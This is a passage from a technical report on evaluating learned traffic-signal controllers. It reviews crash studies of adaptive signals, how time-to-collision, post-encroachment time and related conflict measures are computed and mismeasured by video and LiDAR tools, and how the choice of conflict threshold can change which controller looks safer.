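Increased helmet use is another possible explanation. New rules on non-motorised vehicles took effect on 1 May, and Beijing News' *两个多月以来，北京电动自行车事故亡人同比减少16人* (2026) reported that helmet use rose from about 45% in April to around 90%. Over roughly the same period, 16 fewer people died in electric-bicycle crashes in Beijing than a year earlier.

### Crash studies of older adaptive signals

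Adaptive systems that don't learn have been in use long enough for researchers to study their crash records. Researchers usually report the results as a crash modification factor, an estimate of R. A factor of 0.83 means 17% fewer crashes than the old signals would have had.

The 2021 federal study covered Florida, Texas and Virginia. *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* (Ma, Fontaine and colleagues, 2015) is a separate study of Virginia, with 235 junction-years of data from before the change and 66 from after it. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals, which for Ma and colleagues are calculated from the published standard errors.

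| Study | Junctions | Design | All crashes | Injury and fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Highway Administration, Florida | 45, plus 42 for comparison | Before and after, full Bayes | 1.04 (0.92–1.17) | 1.03 (0.85–1.24) |
| Federal Highway Administration, Texas | 25 | Before and after, no comparison group | 1.00, not significant | 1.11, not significant |
| Federal Highway Administration, Virginia | 68 | Before and after, no comparison group | 0.87, significant only at the 10% level | 0.64, significant |
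| Ma and colleagues, Virginia | 47 | Before and after, Empirical Bayes | 0.83 (0.73–0.93) | 0.92 (0.76–1.08) |

The Florida design is the most convincing of the three federal ones. Its comparison junctions received the same adaptive system in 2017, after the crash data ended, so they were probably similar to the treated ones. The study included 1,093 crashes after installation, far more than a small pilot would produce. But its interval extends to a 17% increase, so it couldn't rule out an increase of more than 10% under adaptive control.

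The two Virginia studies differ on which crashes fell. Ma and colleagues found the main benefit in property-damage-only crashes, while the federal team found a large reduction in injury crashes but none in property-damage-only crashes. In Texas, the only significant result was a 44% drop in rear-end crashes, a size the researchers themselves called surprising. They had only two full years of data from before the 2012 installation, and they estimated an underlying rise in rear-end crashes of about 16% a year. The estimated drop depends heavily on that trend.

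Pennsylvania's results have become less favourable as the number of junctions has grown. The CMF Clearinghouse, a federal database of crash modification factors, lists factors of 0.87 for multi-vehicle crashes (standard error 0.058) and 0.5 for more severe crashes from a 2018 study by Khattak and colleagues. But *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (2020) used statewide data and found slightly more crashes in total and slightly fewer injury crashes, though neither change was significant. *Comparison of safety effect estimates from propensity scores-potential outcomes framework* (2024) applied two methods to 338 junctions. Both indicated slight increases in crashes, though some weren't significant.

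Oakland County, Michigan, runs one of the larger American installations of the adaptive signal system SCATS. Fink (2013), in *Safety Benefits of Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, used data from 498 junctions to compare the county with similar places elsewhere in Michigan, and estimated that right-angle crashes could be up to 19.3% lower with SCATS. A 2016 article from the same research found a significant increase in non-serious injuries and no significant reduction in serious injuries or deaths. Comparing different places at the same time avoids regression to the mean, but any other difference between Oakland County and the rest of the state could be mistaken for an effect of the signals. An earlier study of the county compared nine SCATS junctions with 14 fixed-time ones and found 16.8% fewer crashes per mile, but the difference was not statistically significant.

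Together, these studies make a large change in total crashes unlikely, but they don't show whether the typical effect is a small benefit or a small harm.

### Why these results may not carry over

The treated junctions in both Florida and Virginia used the same brand of adaptive system, InSync, but the federal study found a factor of 1.04 in one state and 0.87 in the other. Results that vary that much between states for one product are a weak basis for predicting the safety of a different kind of controller.

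Learned controllers also change traffic differently from older adaptive systems, which mostly adjust cycle length, the division of green time and the coordination between neighbouring signals. Ma and colleagues expected adaptive control to reduce crashes because it reduces stops on the main road. A learned controller that picks each phase freely might instead switch more often to reduce delay, and so cause more rear-end crashes than an adaptive system would.

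The older studies are still useful for planning. They suggest that an evaluation should be designed to detect an effect of perhaps 5% to 15%, which requires far more data than the 20% effect in the example above.

### Retraining restarts the count

Chen and colleagues list "continuous self-improvement" among the attractions of reinforcement learning, but it makes crash counts harder to interpret. When an operator retrains a controller, the new policy may time the signals differently, and crashes under the old policy are then only indirect evidence about the new one.

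If a city runs a learned controller at ten junctions and retrains it every six months, each version provides five junction-years of data. Even with 18 junction-years of earlier data, at 20 crashes per junction per year, a version would have to cut crashes by about 31% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Few of the studies of adaptive control found a reduction that large.

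The city could freeze the policy until it has enough data, but the finding would apply directly only to that version, and the operator would go without improvements in the meantime. An evaluator could instead pool all the versions and estimate the average effect of running a controller that changes twice a year. That may be good enough for deciding whether to keep buying the system, but it can hide a bad update. If three versions each reduce crashes by 10% and the fourth, now running, increases them by 20%, the pooled ratio is about 0.98, which still indicates a slight reduction.

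## How time-to-collision and related measures are calculated

Near misses, or conflicts, are far more frequent than crashes, so an evaluator may be able to collect enough of them between retrainings. But conflicts do not leave damage as evidence. Evaluators identify them by measuring the paths of two road users and applying a formula, so measurement errors can lead evaluators to count conflicts that never happened or miss ones that did.

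The standard formulas date from the 1970s. *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool* (Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif, 2023) credits Hayward with introducing time-to-collision (TTC) in 1972 and cites a 1978 paper by Allen and colleagues for post-encroachment time (PET).

### From sensor to number

*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) divides the work into seven steps, from collecting video to analysing safety. Liu (2026), in *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Object Detection and Tracking Methods for Transportation Applications*, describes a typical calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

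1. A neural network detects each road user in a video frame and draws a box around it.
2. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so that each car keeps one identity.
3. The software converts positions in the image to metres on the road, using at least four points whose real locations are known. It fills short gaps, smooths the path and works out speed from the change in position.
4. For each pair of road users, it extends both paths at constant speed and direction and checks whether they would collide. Repeating this in every frame gives a series of TTC values.
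5. The lowest value in the series represents the encounter.

PET doesn't need the fourth step, because it uses the paths that people actually took.

The last step prevents double counting. In *PRISA*, Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026) installed two LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser light, at a signalised junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee. In ten minutes their system recorded 1,190 TTC readings below 1.5 seconds from only 257 pairs of vehicles. It took five readings a second, so a pair that stayed below that threshold for two seconds could contribute ten.

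### The formulas

When one vehicle follows another,

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

The gap is measured from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. TTC exists only when the follower is faster than the leader. A follower travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s, has a TTC of 10 / (15 − 10) = 2.0 seconds.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would bring the follower down to the leader's speed just before contact:

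DRAC = (follower's speed − leader's speed)² / (2 × gap)

For the same pair, this gives 25 / 20 = 1.25 m/s². That is mild braking, well below the roughly 3 m/s² that engineers assume when they time yellow lights. The formula applies when the follower brakes immediately and the leader holds its speed, so a driver with a one-second reaction time would have to brake harder.

PET requires two moments at the place where the paths cross:

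PET = time the second road user arrives − time the first one leaves

If a left-turning car's rear bumper clears the conflict area at 12.0 seconds and an oncoming car's front bumper reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds.

Delta-V is the change in speed that a vehicle would undergo in a collision. If the two vehicles stay together after impact,

Delta-V of vehicle 1 = mass 2 / (mass 1 + mass 2) × relative speed at impact

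For vehicles travelling at speeds v₁ and v₂, with an angle θ between their directions, the relative speed is √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ). Because no collision occurred, the analyst has to assume an impact speed, often by supposing that neither driver brakes.

The table compares three pairs of equally heavy vehicles with the same TTC.

| Follower and leader | Gap | TTC | DRAC | Delta-V without braking |
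| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m/s behind 10 m/s | 10 m | 2.0 s | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s behind 2 m/s | 2 m | 2.0 s | 0.25 m/s² | 0.5 m/s |
| 15 m/s towards a stopped car | 30 m | 2.0 s | 3.75 m/s² | 7.5 m/s |

The slow pair might be two cars creeping forward in a queue, where a collision would probably do no more than scratch a bumper. The driver approaching a stopped car must brake 15 times as hard, and a collision would change each car's speed 15 times as much. A count based on TTC alone weights these encounters equally. A controller could therefore appear safer by replacing many creeping conflicts with fewer fast ones.

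### Matching the measure to the encounter

TTC and DRAC work best for rear-end encounters because they depend on how fast the gap is closing. PET is a poor choice because it can be short even when the gap is constant. For example, two cars travelling at a steady 15 m/s with a 15-metre gap have a PET of 1.0 second at every point on the road.

PET suits right-angle encounters, such as when a driver enters late and clears the junction just before cross traffic arrives. The two vehicles may never have been on a collision course, so they may have no TTC even if they narrowly missed each other.

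PET is also better suited to left turns across oncoming traffic. A turning car keeps changing direction, so projecting its path in a straight line can predict a collision that wouldn't happen or miss one that would. These turns deserve attention. Kondyli and colleagues cite a study of 40 junctions in Bellevue, Washington, in which most conflicts with a PET below 2 seconds involved a left-turning vehicle and one going straight.

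Pedestrians stop and change direction abruptly, which again makes PET safer to use than TTC. But PET should be reported with the vehicle's speed or Delta-V. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg person, the formula gives the person a Delta-V of about 95% of the car's speed.

Bang and colleagues similarly use TTC for following vehicles and a predicted PET for other encounters. They predict PET because it can be measured only after the event, too late for a warning. An evaluator comparing two controllers doesn't need a warning, and can avoid the prediction error by using the measured PET.

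### What the measures miss

All of these measures can mislead when a driver takes evasive action. Islam and Das (2026) note in *HERMES* that TTC can raise a false alarm when a driver is already braking or turning away. PET can instead make a near miss look harmless. If a driver makes an emergency stop just short of a pedestrian, the car may not cross the pedestrian's path until several seconds later, which produces a long PET. DRAC gives the braking that the situation required, which may differ from what the driver did.

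The usual TTC formula also covers only movement along the direction of travel, so it misses sideswipes. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 encounters in which an articulated lorry cut in front of a car. An existing version of TTC that includes sideways movement identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes, and their new version identified 14. At a junction, missing sideswipes matters most where drivers change lanes to get around a queue.

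None of these measures can detect a single-vehicle crash, because each formula needs two road users. A motorcyclist who falls while braking for an unexpected yellow, with nobody close behind, produces no conflict. Gettman and Head's 2003 federal report, *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, also listed pedestrian and U-turn collisions among the types its measures for simulated traffic didn't represent.

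### Testing a commercial tool in Kansas

Kondyli and colleagues tested a video tool from Transoft Solutions at two signalised junctions in Overland Park, Kansas. They ran 120 hours of weekday footage through it, drew a random sample of about 10% of the events it measured at under 5 seconds, and timed those events by hand, frame by frame. The table gives the average size of the tool's error, in seconds and as a percentage of the hand-timed value.

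| Measure and class | Rain, peak | Sun, peak | Sun, off-peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PET, 0–2 s | 0.37 (28%) | 0.33 (24%) | 0.25 (17%) |
| PET, 2–3 s | 0.36 (18%) | 0.35 (17%) | 0.32 (15%) |
| PET, 3–5 s | 0.27 (8%) | 0.27 (7%) | 0.27 (8%) |
| TTC, 0–2 s | 0.23 (15%) | 0.24 (19%) | – |
| TTC, 2–3 s | 0.40 (20%) | 0.31 (14%) | 0.31 (14%) |
| TTC, 3–5 s | 0.17 (5%) | 0.21 (6%) | 0.17 (5%) |

(The missing value is one that the published table gives as identical to the PET figure, possibly because of a copying slip.)

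The percentage errors were largest for the closest encounters, which matter most for safety. For PET in the 0–2 second class, the tool's errors were almost all overestimates, which made close encounters look less dangerous than they were. In sunny peak hours, the tool's average was 1.78 seconds and the hand-timed average was 1.45 seconds, a difference equal to the average error.

The effect of rain is less certain. The 0–2 second class included only 16 PET and 12 TTC events in rain. All 12 TTC events came from the junction where the tool was more accurate, which is why rain seems to make no difference to TTC in that row. At that junction alone, the average error was 0.23 seconds in rain and 0.19 seconds in peak-hour sun.

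Kondyli and colleagues attribute the bias to the tool's difficulty in locating front and rear bumpers. They describe it as consistent across all deployments, but in sunny peak hours the average PET error for the closest encounters was 0.36 seconds at one junction and 0.26 seconds at the other. A perfectly consistent error would do limited harm to a comparison of two controllers. Transoft was also expected to correct the problem in an update. If a city installed such an update at the same time as a new controller, measured PET values would fall and recorded conflicts would rise, and the new controller would wrongly appear to have caused the increase.

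The Kansas test also couldn't show how many conflicts the tool had missed, because the sample contained only events that the tool had found.

### One junction, three detectors

Liu measured missed conflicts using video of a busy junction in Hanover, Germany, in which people had labelled every road user's position. He ran three detection programs on the footage, all with the same tracking software, and compared the results with the labelled paths.

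| Source of the paths | Encounters with TTC of 1.5 s or less | Encounters with PET of 1.5 s or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 115 | 283 |
| CenterNet2D | 126 | 128 |
| YOLOv8 | 629 | 214 |
| CenterNet3D | 578 | 499 |

The object detectors YOLOv8 and CenterNet3D produced at least five times too many time-to-collision (TTC) conflicts. CenterNet3D often estimated vehicles' headings incorrectly. Its estimate of a vehicle's angle changed by an average of 56 degrees between frames, compared with 0.6 degrees in the labels. The boxes around vehicles rotated with these estimates and sometimes overlapped, which registered as collisions.

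Among encounters that Liu could match one to one with the labels, CenterNet2D's typical TTC error was 5.3 seconds, so its TTC count was close to the true one only because false conflicts replaced missed ones. PET was much more accurate for individual encounters, with a typical error of 0.7 seconds, because it depends on two moments rather than on speed throughout the encounter. Even so, CenterNet2D found fewer than half of the PET conflicts. It found 91% as many encounters with any PET value as there were in the labels, but its values tended to be slightly too long, which pushed many encounters past 1.5 seconds.

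Liu then tested two detectors on a second camera at the same junction without retraining them. Both missed around 80% of the encounters that had a TTC. CenterNet2D still reported 122 TTC conflicts, compared with 104 in the labels, so an evaluator without labels might not have noticed the problem. YOLOv8 tracked only 3 of 53 pedestrians and reported none of the 42 car–pedestrian TTC conflicts. If a contractor moves the camera while installing a new controller, errors like these could easily be larger than any real change in safety.

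### LiDAR and newer video models

LiDAR works in the dark and measures distance directly, but prediction can still introduce errors. In the same ten minutes, the Chattanooga system tracked only 842 vehicles but flagged 783 pairs with a short predicted PET, in addition to the 257 pairs with a short TTC. Bang and colleagues attribute the high PET count partly to a model that initially predicted that slowing or turning vehicles would go straight on, into the path of cross traffic. The system also assigns a predicted PET of zero when it predicts that neither vehicle will leave the shared area within 2.4 seconds. About 98% of the PET readings it flagged at any setting were below half a second.

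The TTC results need checking too. A rate of 257 pairs in ten minutes is one every 2.3 seconds, which seems too frequent for near misses in the ordinary sense. The published formula uses the absolute difference between the two speeds, so taken literally it would give a TTC even when the leader is pulling away, as happens in every queue when the light turns green. The accompanying text, however, describes a follower that is catching up. Bang and colleagues report how many conflicts the system flagged but not how many a human observer would confirm.

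Islam and Das trained a neural network to classify short traffic sequences from the positions and movements of everyone in the scene. When they tested it at a second junction without retraining, it detected 91% of conflict sequences and raised false alarms on 5% of the others. Because only 5.8% of the test sequences contained a conflict, nearly half of its alarms would be false (about 47 false and 53 correct per 1,000 sequences). The labels used to score the network also came from surrogate measures calculated from the same kind of video, so the test shows agreement with those formulas rather than with human judgement.

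Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticConflictLens*, built an AI agent that searches long recordings for conflicts described in plain language, then checks each candidate. They tested it on 96 hours of annotated video from Bellevue and New York. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts found, was 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York. If those two shares were equal, the agent would miss about one real conflict in six in Bellevue and one in five in New York, and similar proportions of the conflicts it flagged would be false. It inspected only about a tenth of the footage, so it could be useful for choosing clips for people to review. A comparison of signal controllers would require those error rates to stay the same before and after the switch.

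### How small errors change the count

Suppose a follower at 15 m/s is 7 metres behind a leader at 10 m/s. The TTC is 1.4 seconds, which counts as a conflict if the threshold is 1.5 seconds. If the software overestimates the leader's speed as 10.5 m/s, the TTC becomes 1.56 seconds and the event no longer counts as a conflict. Overestimating the gap by 0.6 metres instead gives a similar TTC of 1.52 seconds.

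TTC is more sensitive to speed errors in slow traffic, so the encounters with the least potential for harm are the easiest to misclassify. For the slow-moving pair in the earlier table, with a closing speed of 1 m/s, the same error of 0.5 m/s could change the TTC from 2.0 seconds to either 1.3 or 4.0.

Tracking errors can make stationary vehicles register as conflicts. If two cars are queued 1.5 metres apart and filmed at 30 frames a second, and the box around the rear car shifts forward by 5 centimetres between frames, the software calculates a speed of 1.5 m/s and a TTC of 1.0 second. Smoothing reduces such errors, but heavy smoothing can also hide real braking. Using the lowest TTC from each encounter increases the effect of tracking errors, because a single bad frame can determine the result.

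In *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025), Liu and two colleagues tested three trackers on footage from a moving car. All three reported too many encounters, with TTCs that were too low. Correcting the apparent motion of stationary road users removed a large share of the false encounters.

### When the error depends on the queue

A learned controller that reduces delay will usually change queue lengths, and therefore how many stationary vehicles are in view. Suppose both controllers produce 100 real conflicts a day, and the software adds two false ones for every 100 vehicles that stop. If 5,000 vehicles stop under the old controller and 3,000 under the new one, the recorded totals are 200 and 160. The new controller appears to cut conflicts by 20%, although the number of real conflicts is the same. A change in the police reporting rate biases crash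 comparisons in the same way, and more days of video won't remove the bias.

The bias can also make the controller with longer queues look safer, because vehicles in dense traffic hide one another from the camera and the software may miss conflicts. In Kansas, the tool overestimated the shortest PETs by about 0.33 seconds in sunny peak hours and 0.25 off-peak. It would then measure a true PET of 1.2 seconds as 1.53 at peak times and 1.45 off-peak, so the encounter would fall below a 1.5-second threshold only off-peak.

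An evaluator can't tell in advance which effect will be larger. The best check is to have people review a random sample of video from each controller, including stretches where the software found no conflicts, and calculate the rates of missed and false conflicts separately for short and long queues. A single accuracy figure for the whole study would hide any difference in error rates between short and long queues, and that difference could bias the comparison between controllers.

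## Where to set the threshold for a conflict

Even with perfect measurements, an evaluator has to decide how close an encounter must be to count as a conflict. Many studies use a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 1.5 seconds, largely out of habit. Changing this threshold changes the number of conflicts counted and sometimes which of two controllers looks safer.

### Where 1.5 seconds came from

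Hayward's *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972) graded each encounter by its lowest time-to-collision, according to Davis, Hourdos and Xiong's *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*.

The 1.5-second cut-off goes back at least to the Swedish traffic conflict technique, which researchers at Lund University developed in the 1970s for trained roadside observers. An early version for urban junctions classed a conflict as serious if a road user began to brake or swerve less than 1.5 seconds before the expected collision. Hayward's measure, the minimum TTC, is usually lower than the TTC at that moment because TTC tends to keep falling after the driver starts braking.

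A driver travelling at 15 m/s who starts braking 30 metres from a stopped car has a TTC of 2.0 seconds at that moment. Braking at 4 m/s² stops the driver about 1.9 metres short of the other car, but the TTC drops to about 0.97 seconds on the way. The early Swedish rule would not class this as serious, but a rule based on the lowest TTC would count it as a conflict.

SSAM, the Federal Highway Administration's software for finding conflicts in simulated traffic, uses a default threshold of 1.5 seconds, which the agency attributes to earlier research. SSAM applies the threshold to the lowest time-to-collision, so it counts more events than the same threshold did in Sweden.

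Some researchers base the threshold on drivers' reaction time. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites typical response times of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, which would make 1.5 seconds a cautious choice.

### Why one number doesn't suit every encounter

Al-Haideri and colleagues report that earlier research supports TTC thresholds from about 0.5 to 6 seconds. Speed is one reason for the wide range. For a stationary obstacle, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is speed / (2 × TTC). At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a vehicle needs gentle braking of 1.7 m/s² at 18 km/h, hard braking of 5 m/s² at 54 km/h, and 8.3 m/s² at 90 km/h, which is close to the limit on a dry road.

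Swedish researchers ran into this problem at rural junctions and made the threshold depend on speed. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018) grades each conflict by the speed and the time left before a collision when evasive action begins, and classes it as serious if it falls above a set line on a chart of these two values.

The right threshold also depends on the measure. In Liu's labelled video from Hanover, a 1.5-second threshold gave more than twice as many conflicts by post-encroachment time (PET) as by TTC. *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?* (Borsos, Farah and colleagues, 2020) compared TTC with T2 for left-turning and straight-moving vehicles at a signalised junction. T2 is the expected time until the second vehicle reaches the point where the paths cross, and it doesn't require the vehicles to be on a collision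 course. The two measures were interchangeable only with a stricter threshold for T2.

For pedestrians, some researchers have used distance instead of time. Davis and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Güttinger that defined a serious conflict as a sudden reaction to avoid a collision, with the parties about one metre apart or less. Sideways distance also matters for vehicles where drivers don't keep to lanes. *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* (2024) used video from four T-junctions in India and found that combining TTC with the sideways gap significantly improved the assessment of risk.

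### Many doubtful events or a few relevant ones

A loose threshold counts a lot of ordinary driving as conflicts, such as following another vehicle closely at low speed. Davis and colleagues point out that if milder and more severe conflicts have different chances of becoming crashes, a study that mixes them may not find a stable crash-to-conflict ratio.

A strict threshold avoids much of this but leaves very few events. One Federal Highway Administration simulation of an ordinary signalised junction in heavy traffic produced an average of 115.6 conflicts per hour with a TTC of up to 1.5 seconds, 3.8 with a TTC of up to 1.0 second and 1.2 with a TTC of up to 0.5 seconds. By the formula used earlier for crashes, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 354 events under the old controller. Collecting that many would take 3 hours of such traffic at the 1.5-second threshold, 93 hours at 1.0 second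 and 295 hours at 0.5 seconds. These are minimums, because the simulated counts varied more than they would under the Poisson model.

Real junctions can require long observation too. Laureshyn and Várhelyi note that 30 hours at a site used to yield enough serious conflicts for a safety analysis, but that 75 to 80 hours was barely enough in more recent work. They attribute the change to safer roads. Measurement errors also matter more at strict thresholds. An error of 0.3 seconds, typical of the closest encounters in the Kansas test, is more than half of a 0.5-second threshold.

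### How the choice can reverse a comparison

Suppose a city films controllers A and B for the same number of hours in similar traffic. A has 100 events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, including 5 below 0.5 seconds. B has 70 below 1.5 seconds, including 10 below 0.5 seconds. B has 30% fewer conflicts at the looser threshold, but A has half as many as B at the stricter one, so each vendor could advertise a correct figure that favours its own product.

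Whether A or B is safer depends on how much more dangerous the closest events are. If each event between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds has a weight of 1 and each event below 0.5 seconds has a weight of w, the totals are 95 + 5w for A and 60 + 10w for B. These are equal when w is 7, so B is safer if the closest events are less than seven times as dangerous as the others, and A is safer if they are more than seven times as dangerous. The counts contain no information about w.

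The closest events probably matter most, but they are rare, so a difference between the controllers is harder to distinguish from chance. If the controllers were equally safe, counts as far apart as 100 and 70 would arise only about 2% of the time, but counts as far apart as 5 and 10 would arise about 30% of the time. If the closest events really are twice as common under B, the city would need roughly five times as much video for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

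### The federal tests of 11 pairs of designs

The Federal Highway Administration got a similar result when it tested SSAM on 11 pairs of simulated road designs, at three traffic levels with ten runs each. According to the agency's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, one design often had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones. The researchers rated six of the 11 comparisons at least partly inconclusive. Only two matched what crash models or established engineering opinion would predict, and in one of those the researchers had expected no clear difference.

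One pair compared a diamond interchange, which has two sets of signals on the main road, with a design that has a single set. In light traffic, the single-signal design had 35 conflicts an hour instead of 79.6, but the average change in speed that a collision would have caused was 12% higher. The researchers noted that the design mostly removed rear-end conflicts, which tend to be milder, so the average could rise without anyone driving more dangerously. But the average also rose among rear-end conflicts and among lane-change conflicts, so a change in the mix of types can't fully explain the increase. A count of severe conflicts would be more useful than an average, because removing mild conflicts doesn't change the count.

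Another pair is closer to what a learned controller might do. It compared protected left turns with permitted ones, where drivers pick a gap. The Federal Highway Administration obtained these hourly averages in medium traffic:

| Conflict type | TTC up to 0.5 s: permitted / protected | TTC up to 1.0 s: permitted / protected | TTC up to 1.5 s: permitted / protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing | 5.2 / 0.6 | 8.1 / 0.8 | 10.1 / 1.8 |
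| Rear-end | 5.3 / 5.2 | 17.2 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 42.9 |
| Lane-change | 3.2 / 7.0 | 7.8 / 12.3 | 13.9 / 19.6 |
| All | 13.7 / 12.8 | 33.1 / 32.6 | 53.7 / 63.3 |

At a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the protected phase appeared to increase total conflicts by 18%, a statistically significant result. At the two stricter thresholds, the total stayed almost the same. Crossing conflicts, which the protected phase is meant to prevent, fell by more than 80% at every threshold. The researchers attributed the extra rear-end conflicts to a longer cycle with a smaller share of green for through traffic, which made more vehicles stop. The crash model they used for comparison predicted a drop from 7.5 to 5 crashes a year, so the change in total conflicts at 1.5 seconds was in the wrong direction.

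The researchers also set a minimum speed, discarding events with a maximum speed below 10 mph. This changed the result of a comparison between ordinary left turns and a layout where drivers instead make a U-turn further along the road. In medium traffic, the U-turn layout had significantly fewer conflicts, with 87.3 an hour against 96.7 for ordinary left turns. But the discarded slow events add about 50 an hour to the U-turn layout and 23 to the ordinary junction. Including them gives totals of roughly 137 and 120, so the ordinary junction looks safer. A controller that changes queue lengths will also change the number of slow encounters, so a minimum speed needs as much justification as a TTC threshold.

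These numbers are a poor guide to real junctions because the researchers left driver behaviour at each simulator's default settings, and some simulated vehicles drove through one another. But the same reversals can occur with video of real traffic whenever two controllers produce different mixes of mild and severe encounters.

### Ways to choose a threshold

Using the conventional threshold of 1.5 seconds makes studies easier to compare and gives researchers little room to pick a favourable number. But the evidence above makes it doubtful that a threshold chosen for one measure, speed and type of encounter works for others.

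Trained observers can judge severity instead, and an analyst can look for the TTC that best separates the events the observers consider serious from the rest. This assumes that people judge danger consistently and that their judgement reflects the risk of a crash. Laureshyn and Várhelyi describe a week-long training course with regular recalibration, because the skill fades. In a before-and-after study, they want the same observer in both periods, who should not have worked on the change being evaluated.

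Observers often treat braking or swerving as a sign of danger. Orsini warns in *A Conflict-Based Approach for Road Safety Analysis* that drivers may react similarly to real and imagined hazards. Many crashes also happen without evasive action, so judging by reactions can miss encounters in which neither driver noticed the other.

A third approach is to count conflicts at many junctions and choose the threshold whose counts best match the crash records. This has the most direct link to safety, but it fits the threshold to incomplete police data. Suppose one junction has 20 vehicle-only crashes, and another has 10 vehicle-only crashes and 12 with pedestrians. At the reporting rates in the Washington comparison, police would record 18 crashes at the first junction and about 17 at the second. A threshold that correctly ranked the second junction as worse would seem to fit the data badly. Trying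 many thresholds on a small set of junctions can also produce a good match by chance.

Analysts can use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to choose a threshold without crash records. They usually reverse the sign of TTC so that closer encounters have higher values. For each candidate threshold, they then calculate the mean excess, the average amount by which events pass it. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and three events at 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, the excesses are 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 seconds, and their mean is 0.7. In theory, once the threshold is strict enough, the mean excess changes linearly as the threshold tightens further. Analysts can instead use a stability plot, which shows the estimated shape of the tail at each threshold. This estimate should level off once the threshold is strict enough. With either method, they pick the loosest threshold beyond which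 the pattern holds, to keep as many events as possible for fitting the tail.

The analyst still has to judge where an uneven line becomes straight. The method also assumes that events are independent and that near misses and crashes come from the same process. Davis and colleagues caution that if ordinary driving and close calls are distinct populations, observing ordinary driving will generally not be enough to estimate the chance of a crash. If an analyst runs the procedure separately for each controller and gets thresholds of 1.6 seconds for one and 1.2 seconds for the other, the two conflict counts aren't comparable.

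Al-Haideri and colleagues looked for the point at which drivers change their behaviour. They used 46,120 one-second observations of cars at a single-lane roundabout, of which 2,045 had a TTC. In each second, their model treats the driver as choosing among nine moves, which combine slowing, keeping speed or accelerating with going left, straight or right. It assumes two hidden classes of behaviour, routine and defensive, and estimates how the probability of the defensive class depends on TTC. For the observations with a TTC, the result was

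probability of defensive driving = 1 / (1 + e^−(3.707/TTC − 1.87))

This gives 86% at 1 second, 65% at 1.5 seconds, 50% at about 2 seconds and 35% at 3 seconds. Behaviour changes gradually, with no sudden shift at 1.5 seconds, so the threshold depends on which point of the curve the analyst picks:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Observations with a TTC | All observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
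| Behaviour changes fastest | 1.13 s | 0.83 s |
| 95th percentile of TTC where defensive driving is more likely | 1.95 s | 4.98 s |
| Defensive and routine driving equally likely | 1.99 s | 6.29 s |
| Extreme value theory, for comparison | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |

The point of fastest change was fairly stable, but the equal-probability point more than tripled when the team included driving without a TTC. For a version of TTC that allows for acceleration, the equal-probability point reached an implausible 34 seconds. The approach also treats defensive driving as the sign of danger, so a distracted driver who heads towards a collision without reacting could be classed as routine. Drivers at a roundabout may also respond differently from drivers facing a yellow light.

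None of these methods gives a threshold that an evaluator could defend as the only right one.

### Comparing the whole curve

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single threshold by plotting the number of events per hour below each TTC value from zero to, say, 3 seconds. An early U.S. Department of Transportation research plan proposed testing whether whole distributions of surrogate measures could be used to distinguish safer designs from less safe ones, and made later tests conditional on the success of that one.

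If one controller's curve lies below the other's throughout, no threshold within that range can reverse the ranking. Weighting the events can't reverse it either, provided that a closer event never gets less weight than a more distant one. In the earlier example, the weighted total equals the number of events below 1.5 seconds plus (w − 1) times the number below 0.5 seconds. A scheme with more steps adds more terms of the same kind, each a count from the curve multiplied by a number that isn't negative, so the controller with the lower count at every threshold has the lower total.

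This holds only if encounters with the same TTC are equally dangerous under both controllers, which they may not be if one controller produces faster encounters or more encounters involving pedestrians. Separate curves for each type of conflict and range of speeds make that assumption more reasonable. They can also show whether a design reduces one type of conflict but increases another. At all three thresholds in the left-turn simulation, the protected phase had fewer crossing conflicts but more lane-change conflicts, so choosing between the designs requires a judgement about how harmful each type is.

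If the curves cross, as A's and B's do, the evaluator also needs an estimate of w to tell which controller is safer. If every credible estimate of w is above 7, A is safer despite having more conflicts in total. If the estimates run from 3 to 20, the evaluator can't rank the two controllers, and reporting only the 1.5-second count would conceal that.

Random variation can create or hide a crossing, especially at strict thresholds, where the curve depends on only a few events. The plot therefore needs uncertainty bands. An analyst can calculate them by repeatedly resampling whole days of video, because events on the same day share weather and traffic.

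### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the most striking result will overstate the evidence. If a new controller has no effect and the evaluator tests crossing, rear-end and lane-change conflicts separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 14% if the counts are independent. Trying several TTC thresholds for each type raises that chance further, but by less than the same number of independent tests would, because the same close events appear in every count. PET thresholds and minimum speeds add more options.

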